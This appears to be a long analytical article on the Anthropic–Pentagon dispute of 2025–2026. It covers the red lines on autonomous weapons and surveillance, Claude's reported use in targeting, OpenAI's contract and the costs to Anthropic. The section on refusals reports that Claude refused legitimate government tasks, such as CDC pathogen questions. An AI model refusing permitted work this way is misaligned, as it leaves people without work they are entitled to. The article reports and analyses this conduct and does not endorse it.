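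But the same is true of OpenAI, Google and xAI, which also train their own models. To single out Anthropic, the government had to show that Anthropic was more likely than the others to plant a fault. The California court found no evidence of this. The Pentagon had said it was auditing its existing Anthropic software for malicious or unintended intrusions, but did not claim to have found any. The two courts gave these facts different legal weight, partly because they applied different statutes.

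Michael also wrote in the memorandum that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that he was referring to a meeting on December 4, 2025. By his account, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at that meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. Anthropic has denied a similar account of the missile defense talks. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any power over operations beyond the usage policy.

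Anthropic cleared itself of the sabotage charge by showing that it gives up all control of a model once the military has it. Without that control, it had to trust the Pentagon to obey the two bans, which is a weakness in its policy.

### Refusals that nobody ordered

The D.C. Circuit majority had a better argument about refusals. It wrote that Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped the model from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". The model can refuse without anyone at Anthropic interfering.

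The government's example in California was the CDC's trouble with Claude in 2025. A public health agency has to ask about dangerous germs, and a commercial model trained to be cautious with such questions may treat the agency's scientists like anyone else. During the contract talks, Anthropic told the Pentagon that the problem was "almost resolved".

The incident is weak evidence of a danger to military operations. The CDC was not using Claude Gov, and Ramasamy said government customers had otherwise given only positive feedback about Claude's performance. The government did not rebut him. The fix also suggests that Anthropic wanted the refusals to stop.

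Still, an intelligence officer can't wait for a supplier to adjust a model, and no developer can predict every prompt users will write during a war. So the Pentagon can reasonably test for unwanted refusals and demand that a supplier fix them. Anthropic could meet this demand for reliability while keeping both bans.

### What is known about Claude in combat

Most of what the public knows about Claude's role in military operations comes from journalists. In the table, "confirmed" means that officials, a court or Anthropic have acknowledged a fact, or that nobody disputes it.

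| Event | Confirmed | Reported | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, January 2026 | Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to a use of Claude that one of its executives had asked about | The executive asked about the capture of Nicolás Maduro, in which the military had used Claude | What Claude did in the operation |
| Iran war, from February 28, 2026 | The US military used "advanced AI tools" | Claude helped find targets as part of the Maven Smart System | How many targets Claude helped to find, and how carefully people checked them |
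| Minab school strike, February 28, 2026 | A missile hit an elementary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children | The missile was probably an American Tomahawk | Whether Claude played any part |

### Venezuela

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president. Donald Trump and General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, then spoke publicly about the operation. An article published by AEI, a conservative think tank, argued that their remarks were specific enough to give anyone at Anthropic good reason to ask whether the military had used the company's technology.

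Michael told the California court that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software vendor that supports the Pentagon, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He named neither the executive nor the operation. According to press reports that Anthropic submitted in the Washington case, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in capturing Maduro, so this was probably the same conversation.

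The America First Policy Institute's *In Claude We Trust?* gives a fuller version. Relying on press reports, the institute wrote that Anthropic had apparently not known about the use of Claude in Venezuela and believed this use might have violated the terms of service. The account is secondhand, and the institute backed the government against Anthropic in court, but the claim that Anthropic did not know fits what the court found about the company's lack of access.

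Michael wrote that the executive's question had raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. The record in California does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the job, about law or morality, or about something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before Trump and Hegseth announced the ban, Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use.

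The D.C. Circuit majority described the episode as a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in the operation, and thought the dispute had left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended". But Michael had written that the contract "clearly permitted" the use, and Amodei agreed that it was acceptable. By the end of February, at least, the two sides had nothing left to dispute about this operation, though the Pentagon could still worry that Anthropic would ask about the next one.

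Whether the contract permitted the use depends partly on what Claude did. Fortune (2026) reported on February 21 that besides the two bans, Anthropic prohibited "lethal" or "kinetic" military applications, meaning those that involve physical force. Any direct part in the gunfire during the raid would probably have violated such a term. Michael similarly complained that he had found a rule against using Claude to plan strikes. But Anthropic was offering to drop most of its rules that winter, and the rules in force on January 3 are not public.

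If the rule was still in force and Claude helped direct the shooting, Anthropic overlooked a violation. If Claude only summarized intelligence beforehand, Anthropic probably had nothing to object to. The episode shows that at least one executive tried to find out how the military had used Claude, but the executive had to ask a contractor, and no other such attempt by anyone at the company is known.

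### Iran and the Maven Smart System

The United States began its war with Iran on February 28, the day after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. CBS News' *Anthropic sues Pentagon, Trump administration over "supply chain risk" designation* reports that commanders kept using Claude, which was then the only AI model authorized for classified networks.

According to Fox News (2026), the military confirmed that it was using "advanced AI tools" in Iran, a phrase that could cover many products, and said that people make the final decisions. The most detailed account of Claude's role is a Bloomberg article, *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026). It reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using the Maven Smart System with Claude and other AI tools. Maven helped generate "points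 of interest", helped staff make decisions and sped up operations.

The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) describes a larger role for Maven, reporting that it generates targets, ranks them by strategic importance and helps match weapons to them. A ranked target with a weapon assigned to it is close to a plan of attack, while a point of interest is a place that an analyst should look at. Neither report shows which of these steps Claude performed and which Maven's other tools did. The Pentagon has since removed Claude from Maven.

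Central Command said that it hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 by April 6. The first day's total works out to one target about every 86 seconds. An officer could have spent longer than that on each one, because many people work at once and planners may have chosen some targets long before the war. But the total gives an idea of how much checking the military would have to do if it wanted a person to examine every target carefully.

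Jack Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, warned at a Stanford University workshop in June that adding Claude to Maven could have unexpected effects and dilute human judgment. "You may have a thousand targets, but are they the right targets?" he asked. AI is supposed to give officers more time to think, but he feared that ambitious ones would use the time to make more decisions instead of better ones.

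Amodei defended the work when Emily Chang asked him whether he was comfortable with Claude's role in hitting more targets and killing people faster. He said that he supported making the US military more effective, because strength deters wars, and that policy has to stay with military decision makers. He did not deny that Claude had such a role. His answer matches what he wrote before the war, and it confirms that Anthropic did not regard help with targeting as a violation of its limits.

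### From data to a strike

The ban on autonomous warfare covers little of this process. Suppose, for example, that the military is looking for missiles an enemy has hidden near a port.

1. Drones film the area, and other units send in intercepted messages and written reports.
2. Image software notices trucks at a warehouse. Claude finds three reports that mention the same address, and the system marks the warehouse as a point of interest.
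3. Claude writes a summary of the evidence that the warehouse holds missiles. An analyst reads it and classifies the building as a military target.
4. The system ranks the warehouse eleventh on that day's list and suggests a type of bomb.
5. An officer looks at the evidence and the likely harm to civilians, takes legal advice, and approves the strike.
6. A pilot drops the bomb.

Anthropic's ban does not apply to any of these steps, because a person decides at step 5 whether to attack. The D.C. Circuit's opinion quotes a description of a fully autonomous version, in which Claude would independently identify and classify an object as a military target, determine that the criteria for attacking it were met, and launch the weapon. In the example, the Pentagon would violate the ban if it removed the officer and the pilot and let the software carry out steps 5 and 6. Removing only the analyst at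 step 3 would give Claude more influence, but the officer would still make the decision.

The officer might exercise little judgment. At the 20 seconds per target described in the +972 investigation, one officer could approve 180 strikes in an hour. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against the risks of military AI, told Manson and Chang that human decisions could become little more than a "rubber stamp". In what it has published about the ban, Anthropic does not set a minimum review time or specify what the officer must check.

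Mistakes can pass through the same gap. If the missiles left the warehouse years ago and nobody updated the database, Claude might still summarize the old reports accurately, and the system might still rank the target and choose a weapon as designed. Only a careful analyst or officer would notice that the evidence was out of date.

Some cases are harder to classify. An officer might approve in advance an attack on any missile launcher that appears in a certain area over the next six hours, and leave the software to find the launchers and fire. The ban would probably apply, since nobody intervenes between the software choosing a target and firing at it. But the Pentagon might answer that the officer's order was the human decision. The two sides would then have to settle what the contract means, which is the kind of argument Michael wanted to avoid.

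The example also helps explain why Anthropic can't simply train Claude to obey the ban. At step 3, Claude receives a request to summarize some reports, which could be identical whether an officer or another program will read the summary. A model that refused every such request would be useless for intelligence work, but one that accepted them could become part of an autonomous weapon without any sign of it in the prompt. The surveillance ban raises a similar problem, because a request to match a name with a phone record looks the same whether an agency is investigating one suspect or working through a list of a million people.

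Anthropic could train Claude to refuse the most obvious violations, such as a direct instruction to choose a target and fire. For other violations, Anthropic would need information about the whole system around the model, which only the Pentagon and its contractors have.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, Fox News reported. If he was right, the department would not remove the officer at step 5. But Michael had spoken openly about weapons too fast for people to control, and "human involvement" could mean as little as switching the system on.

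### The school in Minab

A missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab on the first day of the war. Amnesty International counted more than 150 dead, including at least 120 children, according to The Next Web. Baker's earlier account gave a higher toll. Amnesty, Human Rights Watch and several news organizations concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk. Hegseth promised a "thorough probe" in March, and in June the Pentagon was still investigating and had not publicly accepted responsibility.

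Chang asked Amodei about the strike in an interview that Bloomberg reported on June 10. Amodei called it "a really terrible thing to happen" and said he did not know what role Claude or any other AI had played. "We don't have access to, we don't know exactly how these models were used," he said. He argued that military decision makers make terrible mistakes even at the best of times. He also said the use had not violated Anthropic's policies. The company's principle is that a human makes the final decision, and he thought the military had followed it.

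The Next Web objected that Amodei could not know whether a person made the final decision if Anthropic does not know how the military used Claude. The objection is right about the strike itself, because Amodei had no evidence of his own about who approved it or how carefully. He could still fairly say that his rules allow Claude to help with targeting as long as a person approves each attack.

Amodei was more candid than he had to be when he admitted that Anthropic could not tell whether Claude had helped to kill children. He could have declined to discuss a strike under investigation, or repeated Baker's published argument that language models had nothing to do with it. Amodei said the strike illustrated why a human should make the final decision. However, if the military's account of its own procedures is correct, a human did make the final decision in this strike, which hit a school.

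Anthropic never promised to stay out of targeting, so proof that Claude had helped select the school would not show that the company broke its word. Such proof would show, however, that the two bans offer little protection against a mistake by people who are following the rules. Anthropic would also depend on others to learn of Claude's role, since the military holds the prompts, answers and risk scores and is itself investigating the strike.

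## What Anthropic refused in February 2026, and what its rivals signed

The dispute began in fall 2025, when Anthropic was trying to expand its work for the Pentagon. The two sides were discussing whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, a secure platform that gives Pentagon staff access to AI models for unclassified work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses" by the department, its contractors and its subcontractors.

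Later that year, according to Anthropic's complaint, the Pentagon demanded the same terms for every current and future use of Claude, which would include its existing work on classified networks. Before then, Anthropic could have left the GenAI.mil talks and kept its existing business. Refusing the broader demand put all of its defense work at risk.

### Three months of emails

Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, traded emails and draft contract language starting on December 4, 2025. They also met that day, and Michael says Anthropic told the Pentagon at the meeting to call if it needed an exception. He repeated this in a podcast interview transcribed in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), adding that he had asked about a Chinese hypersonic missile the military would have two minutes to shoot down, and that 20 people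 in the room heard the answer. Anthropic denies his account.

The emails are better evidence because both men wrote them before the lawsuit. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes several. In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he hoped to hear Anthropic's "revised POV". Amodei repeated his two limits, and on January 15 he explained his proposed safeguards in detail. Michael called the limits "just not workable" and offered Anthropic "one more chance to align on core principles".

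Michael also wrote, "There is no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive." Anthropic's offer relied on that distinction, because it allowed Claude to support missile defense but not other autonomous weapons. Michael had a point, since the same armed drone can guard a base or clear the way for an attack. A contract that allows only defense therefore has to define what counts as defense.

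On February 15 the two sides were still arguing over drafts. Amodei began an email that day by saying that "some of our intent may have gotten lost" in the exchange of legal language, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026). The court described the private negotiations as staid and respectful throughout. But Michael told the podcast that Anthropic pulled out the day before the deadline while calling Trump a dictator. In his public statement that day, Amodei said nothing like this and asked to keep serving the military.

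The court found that Anthropic agreed to drop "most" of its restrictions but did not list them. Anthropic's standard policy for government customers had banned weapons design, censorship and disinformation campaigns, so it probably agreed to drop some or all of those bans. If they included the ban on disinformation, that is awkward for Anthropic, because Amodei published an essay that same January calling domestic mass propaganda a bright red line. He may have thought that other laws covered it or that the Pentagon would never ask Claude for propaganda aimed at Americans, though he could have said the same about surveillance.

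Michael had a possible conflict of interest. His financial disclosures show he held stock in xAI, which stood to gain if the Pentagon replaced Claude. This is a reason to be careful with his account of the talks, as with Amodei's. The possible conflict doesn't explain the policy, since Hegseth issued the "any lawful use" rule and later set the deadline himself.

### The threats

Anthropic had some warning of the consequences of refusing. In mid-February a senior official told reporters that the Pentagon was considering cutting ties with the company, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The Pentagon was pressing all four of its main AI suppliers to accept the same clause, which covered uses including weapons development and battlefield operations. The complaint quotes another anonymous source as saying the Pentagon would make sure Anthropic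 would "pay a price for forcing our hand".

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, and told them to accept "all lawful uses" by 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27. If they didn't, the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and keep it from working with other agencies or with anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Alternatively, it might force Anthropic to provide Claude without the two restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private companies to supply what national defense requires.

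Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that Claude was essential. The court later made much the same point. The two ideas can coexist, since a military has more reason to worry about whether it can trust a supplier it depends on. But forcing a company to hand over its product makes no sense if the fear is that the company will sabotage it.

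Michael's podcast interview suggests a simpler explanation, which is that compulsion would have kept Claude available, and the designation would have punished Anthropic while the Pentagon found a replacement. He said the Pentagon was "single-threaded on this one vendor" and that he needed time to bring in others. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes defense leaders' alarm when they realized how much they relied on Anthropic.

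### The refusal and the ban

Anthropic then rejected what the Pentagon called its "best and final" offer, Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei told Michael that the department's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines". On February 26, Amodei wrote publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede" to the request. Michael publicly called him a liar with a God complex.

Amodei also promised in his statement that if the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, Claude would stay available "on the expansive terms we have proposed" for as long as the transition required. He had made similar offers privately. Anthropic refused to sign new terms but did not threaten to withdraw what the military already had.

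The two sides kept talking on Friday and came closer to a deal than their public statements suggested. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown*, which draws on reports in The New York Times and The Atlantic, says that earlier Pentagon drafts contained phrases such as "as appropriate", which could have let officials set the promises aside. On Friday morning Anthropic learned that Hegseth's team was ready to make concessions on this wording, which left bulk data on Americans as the remaining obstacle.

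The Pentagon wanted permission to collect and analyze commercial data such as location and web browsing records, according to a Times passage quoted by Restore the Fourth, a group that campaigns against mass surveillance. Anthropic refused. People briefed on the talks said that Michael, on a call with the company's executives, asked to speak to Amodei but could not reach him.

At 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. He ordered the supply chain risk designation and barred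 anyone who did business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

Anthropic learned of this from social media. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* said that neither the Pentagon nor the White House had contacted the company directly about where the negotiations stood. Anthropic repeated that it supported every lawful national security use of AI apart from its two exceptions.

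### What the weapons ban adds to Pentagon policy

No US statute specifically bans autonomous weapons. The main rule is Pentagon Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023. It requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them.

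The directive's "appropriate levels" of judgment do not require a person to approve each attack. A commander who studies an area, decides that it contains only enemy vehicles, and sends a drone to find and destroy them has exercised some judgment, even though nobody reviews the drone's choice of target. The Pentagon could use that drone under the directive if it passed its tests and the senior reviewers approved it.

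Anthropic's ban would still keep Claude out of that drone, even if the Pentagon met all the directive's conditions for building an autonomous weapon. The officials who want the weapon also can't waive the ban. But the ban does nothing to improve a badly tested system that suggests targets to a human, which the directive does cover.

Michael could reasonably ask why Anthropic should override a careful review. The best answer is that Claude isn't reliable enough, but that answer gets weaker if the Pentagon tests the whole weapon and finds that it works.

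### What the surveillance ban adds to the law

The Fourth Amendment protects people against unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) governs much of the electronic spying done for foreign intelligence. But an agency can avoid asking a court by buying data from a broker, as the ACLU and CDT explained in their brief. The Foundation for American Innovation said the agency needs only "a procurement contract". Anthropic meant its ban to cover this gap.

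The harm from such data comes mostly from combining it. Just Security, a site on national security law, compared Amodei's argument with Justice Sonia Sotomayor's opinion in *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case about a GPS tracker on a car. She wrote that GPS monitoring creates "a precise, comprehensive record of a person's public movements", which can reveal political, religious and sexual associations. No other justice joined her opinion, so it isn't binding, but it shows that the concern predates Claude. Scientific American added that surveillance law assumes the records will be read by people, who can read only a limited number of them.

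Anthropic was willing to let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Claude on classified material collected under FISA, which includes some data about Americans. Restore the Fourth objected that the government uses FISA to surveil Americans too. The objection is sound if the aim is to keep AI from searching Americans' communications. Anthropic's position makes more sense if the aim is to stop AI surveillance that no court supervises, because judges have at least some role under FISA but none when an agency buys data.

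The ban was also vague. Peter Asaro, who cofounded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, told Scientific American that any mass data collection an AI looks at "is mass surveillance by simple definition". If he is right, much ordinary intelligence analysis could count as mass surveillance. A senior official complained to Axios about this "gray area" and said the Pentagon could not negotiate over individual cases.

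### A search through purchased location data

Suppose an Army security office is worried about protests outside a base. It pays a data broker for a year of location records on two million phones. The records list a number for each phone but no names.

1. An AI model finds the 4,000 phones that were near the base during any of three protests.
2. It works out where each phone spends most nights, which gives a likely home address.
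3. It matches the addresses with other purchased records and adds names.
4. It lists the churches, clinics and union halls each person visits, and ranks people by how often they meet others on the list.

An analyst who spent ten minutes on each phone would need about 17 working weeks to do this. A model could do it much faster and repeat it after every protest. Amodei was referring to this when he wrote that the law had not caught up.

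Under the "all lawful uses" clause, the office would ask its own lawyers whether the search was lawful. They might say no, because the Pentagon has internal rules on keeping information about Americans and the First Amendment protects peaceful protest. But the office bought the data, so it may not need a warrant. If the lawyers approved the search, the contract would give the supplier no grounds to object, and the people on the list would probably never find out.

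The search would violate Anthropic's terms even if the Pentagon's lawyers had approved it. The office would have to use another model or do without one. Anthropic could not see the search, so the ban would work only if the office obeyed it or someone reported the breach.

A search for one person is harder to classify. If the office looked up only a suspected foreign spy's phone, few people would call it mass surveillance, and Amodei had said he supported lawful counterintelligence. Yet in the last round of talks, Anthropic reportedly wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not use Claude on any unclassified commercial data, which would have ruled out even this search. A broad promise is easier to apply than a ban on "mass" surveillance, but it gives the Pentagon better grounds to complain that Anthropic was blocking legitimate work.

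### What OpenAI signed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, began talks with the Pentagon the day after Hegseth's meeting with Amodei, according to The New York Times' *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). He urged officials not to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and said that OpenAI also opposed mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons. He announced a deal hours after Anthropic's deadline passed, and later called the deal "definitely rushed".

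OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes the contract's main clauses. OpenAI accepted the wording Anthropic had refused, which lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". The contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". It also bars the Pentagon from using them for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information", a limit it ties to existing legal authorities.

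The weapons clause adds little to existing policy. It applies only where some other rule already requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human to approve each strike, so the drone in the earlier example could probably satisfy the contract.

The first surveillance clause was nearly as weak. In the Army example, the Pentagon could argue that a search with a stated purpose and a lawyer's approval was not "unconstrained", or that data anyone could buy was not "private".

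Critics quickly saw the problem, and Altman went back to Michael to ask for changes. On March 2 OpenAI published new language prohibiting "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring of U.S. persons or nationals", including through the purchase or use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on the language but not formally signed it.

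The Army's search would probably violate the amended contract, because the office would be deliberately tracking Americans with purchased data. The new wording is stricter than Anthropic's ban in one respect, since it isn't limited to "mass" surveillance and, read literally, would protect a single suspect. But the Pentagon's lawyers could argue that a search aimed at foreigners had swept in Americans by accident, or that phone numbers without names weren't "identifiable". The clause also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so a court might decide that it forbids only what the law already forbids.

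OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. Anthropic had been willing to serve the NSA. But the two new clauses OpenAI published don't contain the Pentagon's assurance, and The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's muddled explanations that week had raised more questions about how far it would go along with the government.

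| Issue | Anthropic's final position | OpenAI, February 27–28 | OpenAI, after March 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses except two | All lawful purposes | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | Banned, with an exception offered for missile defense | Banned where existing rules require human control | Unchanged |
| Purchased data on Americans | Banned | Not mentioned | Banned for deliberate tracking |
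| Use by the NSA | Allowed for material collected under FISA | Not mentioned | Requires a new agreement |
| Supplier's view of military use | None | OpenAI says it can verify compliance | Unchanged |

### Could OpenAI enforce its limits better?

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had "more guardrails" than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software, and involve engineers with security clearances. It criticized other companies for weakening their models' safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies, which was a fair description of Claude Gov. If OpenAI's system works as described, the company could detect violations itself, whereas Anthropic would have to learn about them from journalists.

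The published clauses don't mention the safety software, though. A version of the contract dated February 27 has a section called "System Oversight", but the government redacted all of it before giving the document to The Intercept. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is allowed to block a use that the Pentagon considers lawful. If it is, the Pentagon gave OpenAI something close to the veto it accused Anthropic of wanting. Otherwise, the software may only alert OpenAI to problems it has no power to stop.

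OpenAI relied on running its models in the cloud to keep them out of autonomous weapons. It argued that a fully autonomous weapon needs "edge deployment", with the model running on the weapon itself. A drone that has to work without a radio link does need this, but a model in a data center could choose targets and send orders to drones while they stayed connected. The Decoder reports that a cloud workaround also came up in Anthropic's talks and failed.

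OpenAI also said its contract would hold the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if the government later loosened them. That would be an advantage over a plain "all lawful uses" clause. In the published text, however, only Directive 3000.09 is tied to a particular version. The contract names other authorities, including the Fourth Amendment, FISA and Executive Order 12333, but the published clauses don't exclude later changes to them. A government lawyer could argue that the contract means whatever version is in force at the time.

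Amodei told his staff on February 27 that the "safety layer" was "safety theater" and that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying about the deal was "straight up lies". He wrote this before the March amendment, about a competitor that had just taken his customer. His criticism of the contract's first version was largely right, but to show that OpenAI lied, he would need evidence that it knew its assurances were false.

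Two of the documents The Intercept obtained indicate that the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimize its model's refusals. OpenAI and the Pentagon say these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision. Even if they are right, the drafts suggest someone at the Pentagon wanted a model that would rarely refuse, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI fully controlling the safety software. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflects all its public red lines.

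### Google, xAI and the later agreements

Michael wanted every AI company on "the same exact terms", Ma reported. By early March he had brought xAI into classified work and was trying to bring in Google. Both companies had agreements for classified networks by September, when The Intercept published the contracts. Grok, xAI's model, and a custom version of ChatGPT were already on GenAI.mil by February, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that month.

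xAI accepted the lawful-use standard before Anthropic's deadline and without a public fight over exceptions. The Intercept found no oversight section like OpenAI's in the papers it received from xAI or Google. That doesn't prove that the companies have no such rights, because the newsroom was still waiting for their classified-network contracts.

The Pentagon signed another round of agreements in May 2026. Hegseth had called for "any lawful use" language in those contracts too in his January memorandum, so a company that wanted Anthropic's exceptions would have had to add them to that clause, as OpenAI did.

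Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wrote to Amodei and the heads of three rivals to ask whether they prohibited government customers from using their models to analyze purchased data, according to The Spokesman-Review. This is the right question, because a company can truthfully say that it opposes "unlawful surveillance" while allowing every search in the Army example.

### A difference of substance or of wording?

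One reading is that the dispute was mostly about wording, since the parties agreed on so much. OpenAI and Anthropic named the same two red lines. The Pentagon told OpenAI that it considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to do it. Within three days of banning Anthropic, the Pentagon accepted a limit on purchased data that looks much like the one it had refused on Friday. On this reading, better-tempered negotiators could have agreed on the wording, but personal hostility or politics got in the way.

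The first reason to think the difference was substantive is that Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even when government lawyers approved a use, while OpenAI's first contract left nearly every such decision to the law as the Pentagon interpreted it. OpenAI's terms still do this for weapons. Anthropic's limits would keep Claude out of a fully autonomous weapon that satisfied Directive 3000.09, but OpenAI's terms might allow its models to be used in one, apart from whatever protection comes from running them in the cloud.

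The second reading is stronger for the deal as it stood on February 27. Anthropic would have given up real protection by signing OpenAI's original terms, particularly for purchased data. The March amendment removed much of the difference on surveillance but left the difference on weapons. OpenAI's surveillance wording has gaps, though Anthropic's surveillance ban was never precise either.

The amendment also weakens the Pentagon's claim that it could accept no exceptions. Buying Americans' data is often legal, yet the Pentagon agreed to a contract that appears to forbid using OpenAI's models to track people with it. Anthropic had asked for a promise about the same kind of data. Even if officials were only ruling out something they never intended to do, they could have given Anthropic the same assurance.

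These events also give some support to Amodei's claim that Anthropic's good practices put pressure on competitors. OpenAI negotiated its limits while Anthropic was publicly refusing to give up its own, and tightened them after critics focused on the issue that had ended Anthropic's talks. OpenAI says it already held these red lines, so Anthropic can't take all the credit. But without the public refusal, few people would have known to ask what the contract allowed the Pentagon to do with purchased data.

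## What the refusal cost Anthropic and what it gained

Anthropic lost its business with the Pentagon, many of its civilian government customers and some work through contractors. Its revenue still more than tripled between the first quarter of 2026 and the third, though it might have grown even faster without the dispute. The harshest penalties never took full effect.

### Customers lost in the first weeks

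Federal agencies began dropping Claude on the day of Trump's order, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The General Services Administration suspended every Anthropic model on USAi, its platform for giving agencies access to AI. The Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs cut off access within a week. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, sent Anthropic stop-work orders. State Department staff received an internal message with instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

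Some of these losses reduced Anthropic's revenue very little at first. Agencies that had taken up its August 2025 offer were paying $1 for a year of Claude, so the company mainly lost the chance to charge them more than a nominal price when the year ended.

Anthropic's business with contractors was potentially worth much more. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told officials to write the ban into all current and future contracts with defense companies. The court found that contractors whose software used Claude had begun reviewing their reliance on Anthropic, and that many were looking to end it. Concern also spread beyond defense, and one partner with an Anthropic contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

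More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to express "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about dealing with the company. They did not necessarily cancel, and some may only have wanted reassurance.

The investment firm 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, also abandoned an investment in Anthropic. A firm so close to the president's family might have stayed away for political reasons even if Anthropic had dropped its two bans, so this loss is hard to attribute to the refusal.

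The dispute also hurt other companies. Trade associations told the court that their members' contracts had been terminated and their partnerships frozen, and that some members had to rebuild the products they sold to the government.

### Seven months to remove Claude

The chief information officer's order gave the Pentagon 180 days, or until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems. The California court's injunction in March did not stop the Pentagon from moving to other suppliers.

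Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workloads to other models. That week, Hegseth wrote that the department had kicked Anthropic out of its building "forever".

The Pentagon missed the September deadline. On September 10, Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Michael said the work on Palantir's Maven Smart System had moved "months ago".

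On October 5 the BBC reported a Pentagon statement that the department had stopped using Claude and other Anthropic products, but the BBC's sources said Claude had still been in Maven only days earlier. The Pentagon may have meant that officers no longer relied on Claude for their main tasks, while the sources may have meant that it was still installed. Otherwise, one of the accounts is wrong. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (Jeong, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's report, attributed the delay in removing Claude to the number of systems that contained it.

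The slow removal probably reduced Anthropic's financial loss, since contractors that kept using Claude would normally have kept paying for it. But Anthropic also lost its place as the only leading supplier on the Pentagon's classified networks, and it may never recover it. Michael told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake whatever happened with Anthropic, because another company might take the lead at any time. Even if the two sides settled their dispute, Anthropic would have to compete with OpenAI, Google and xAI for work it once had to itself.

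Michael also claimed that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster, but he had chosen these replacements and so had every reason to praise them. One official told Vincent anonymously that they pay for Claude at home and can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, which at the time could not build agents or work inside an email inbox, so the difference may have had more to do with the Pentagon's software than with the models.

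### Billions in court, a small impact in public

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, gave the largest estimates of the damage in a sworn declaration in March. He said hundreds of millions of dollars in expected 2026 revenue from Pentagon-related work alone were at risk, according to Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*. He said the government's actions could cut that year's revenue across the whole business by "multiple billions of dollars". If the actions stood, he added, the harm would be "almost impossible to reverse", and nervous investors might make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money.

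Rao's larger figure depended on how customers read Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. A cautious contractor might have stopped using Claude everywhere, including in offices that did no military work. Rao wrote that he had adjusted his estimate to account for how likely each customer was to take this "maximal reading". He expected Anthropic to lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from customers connected with the Pentagon if the full restrictions stood.

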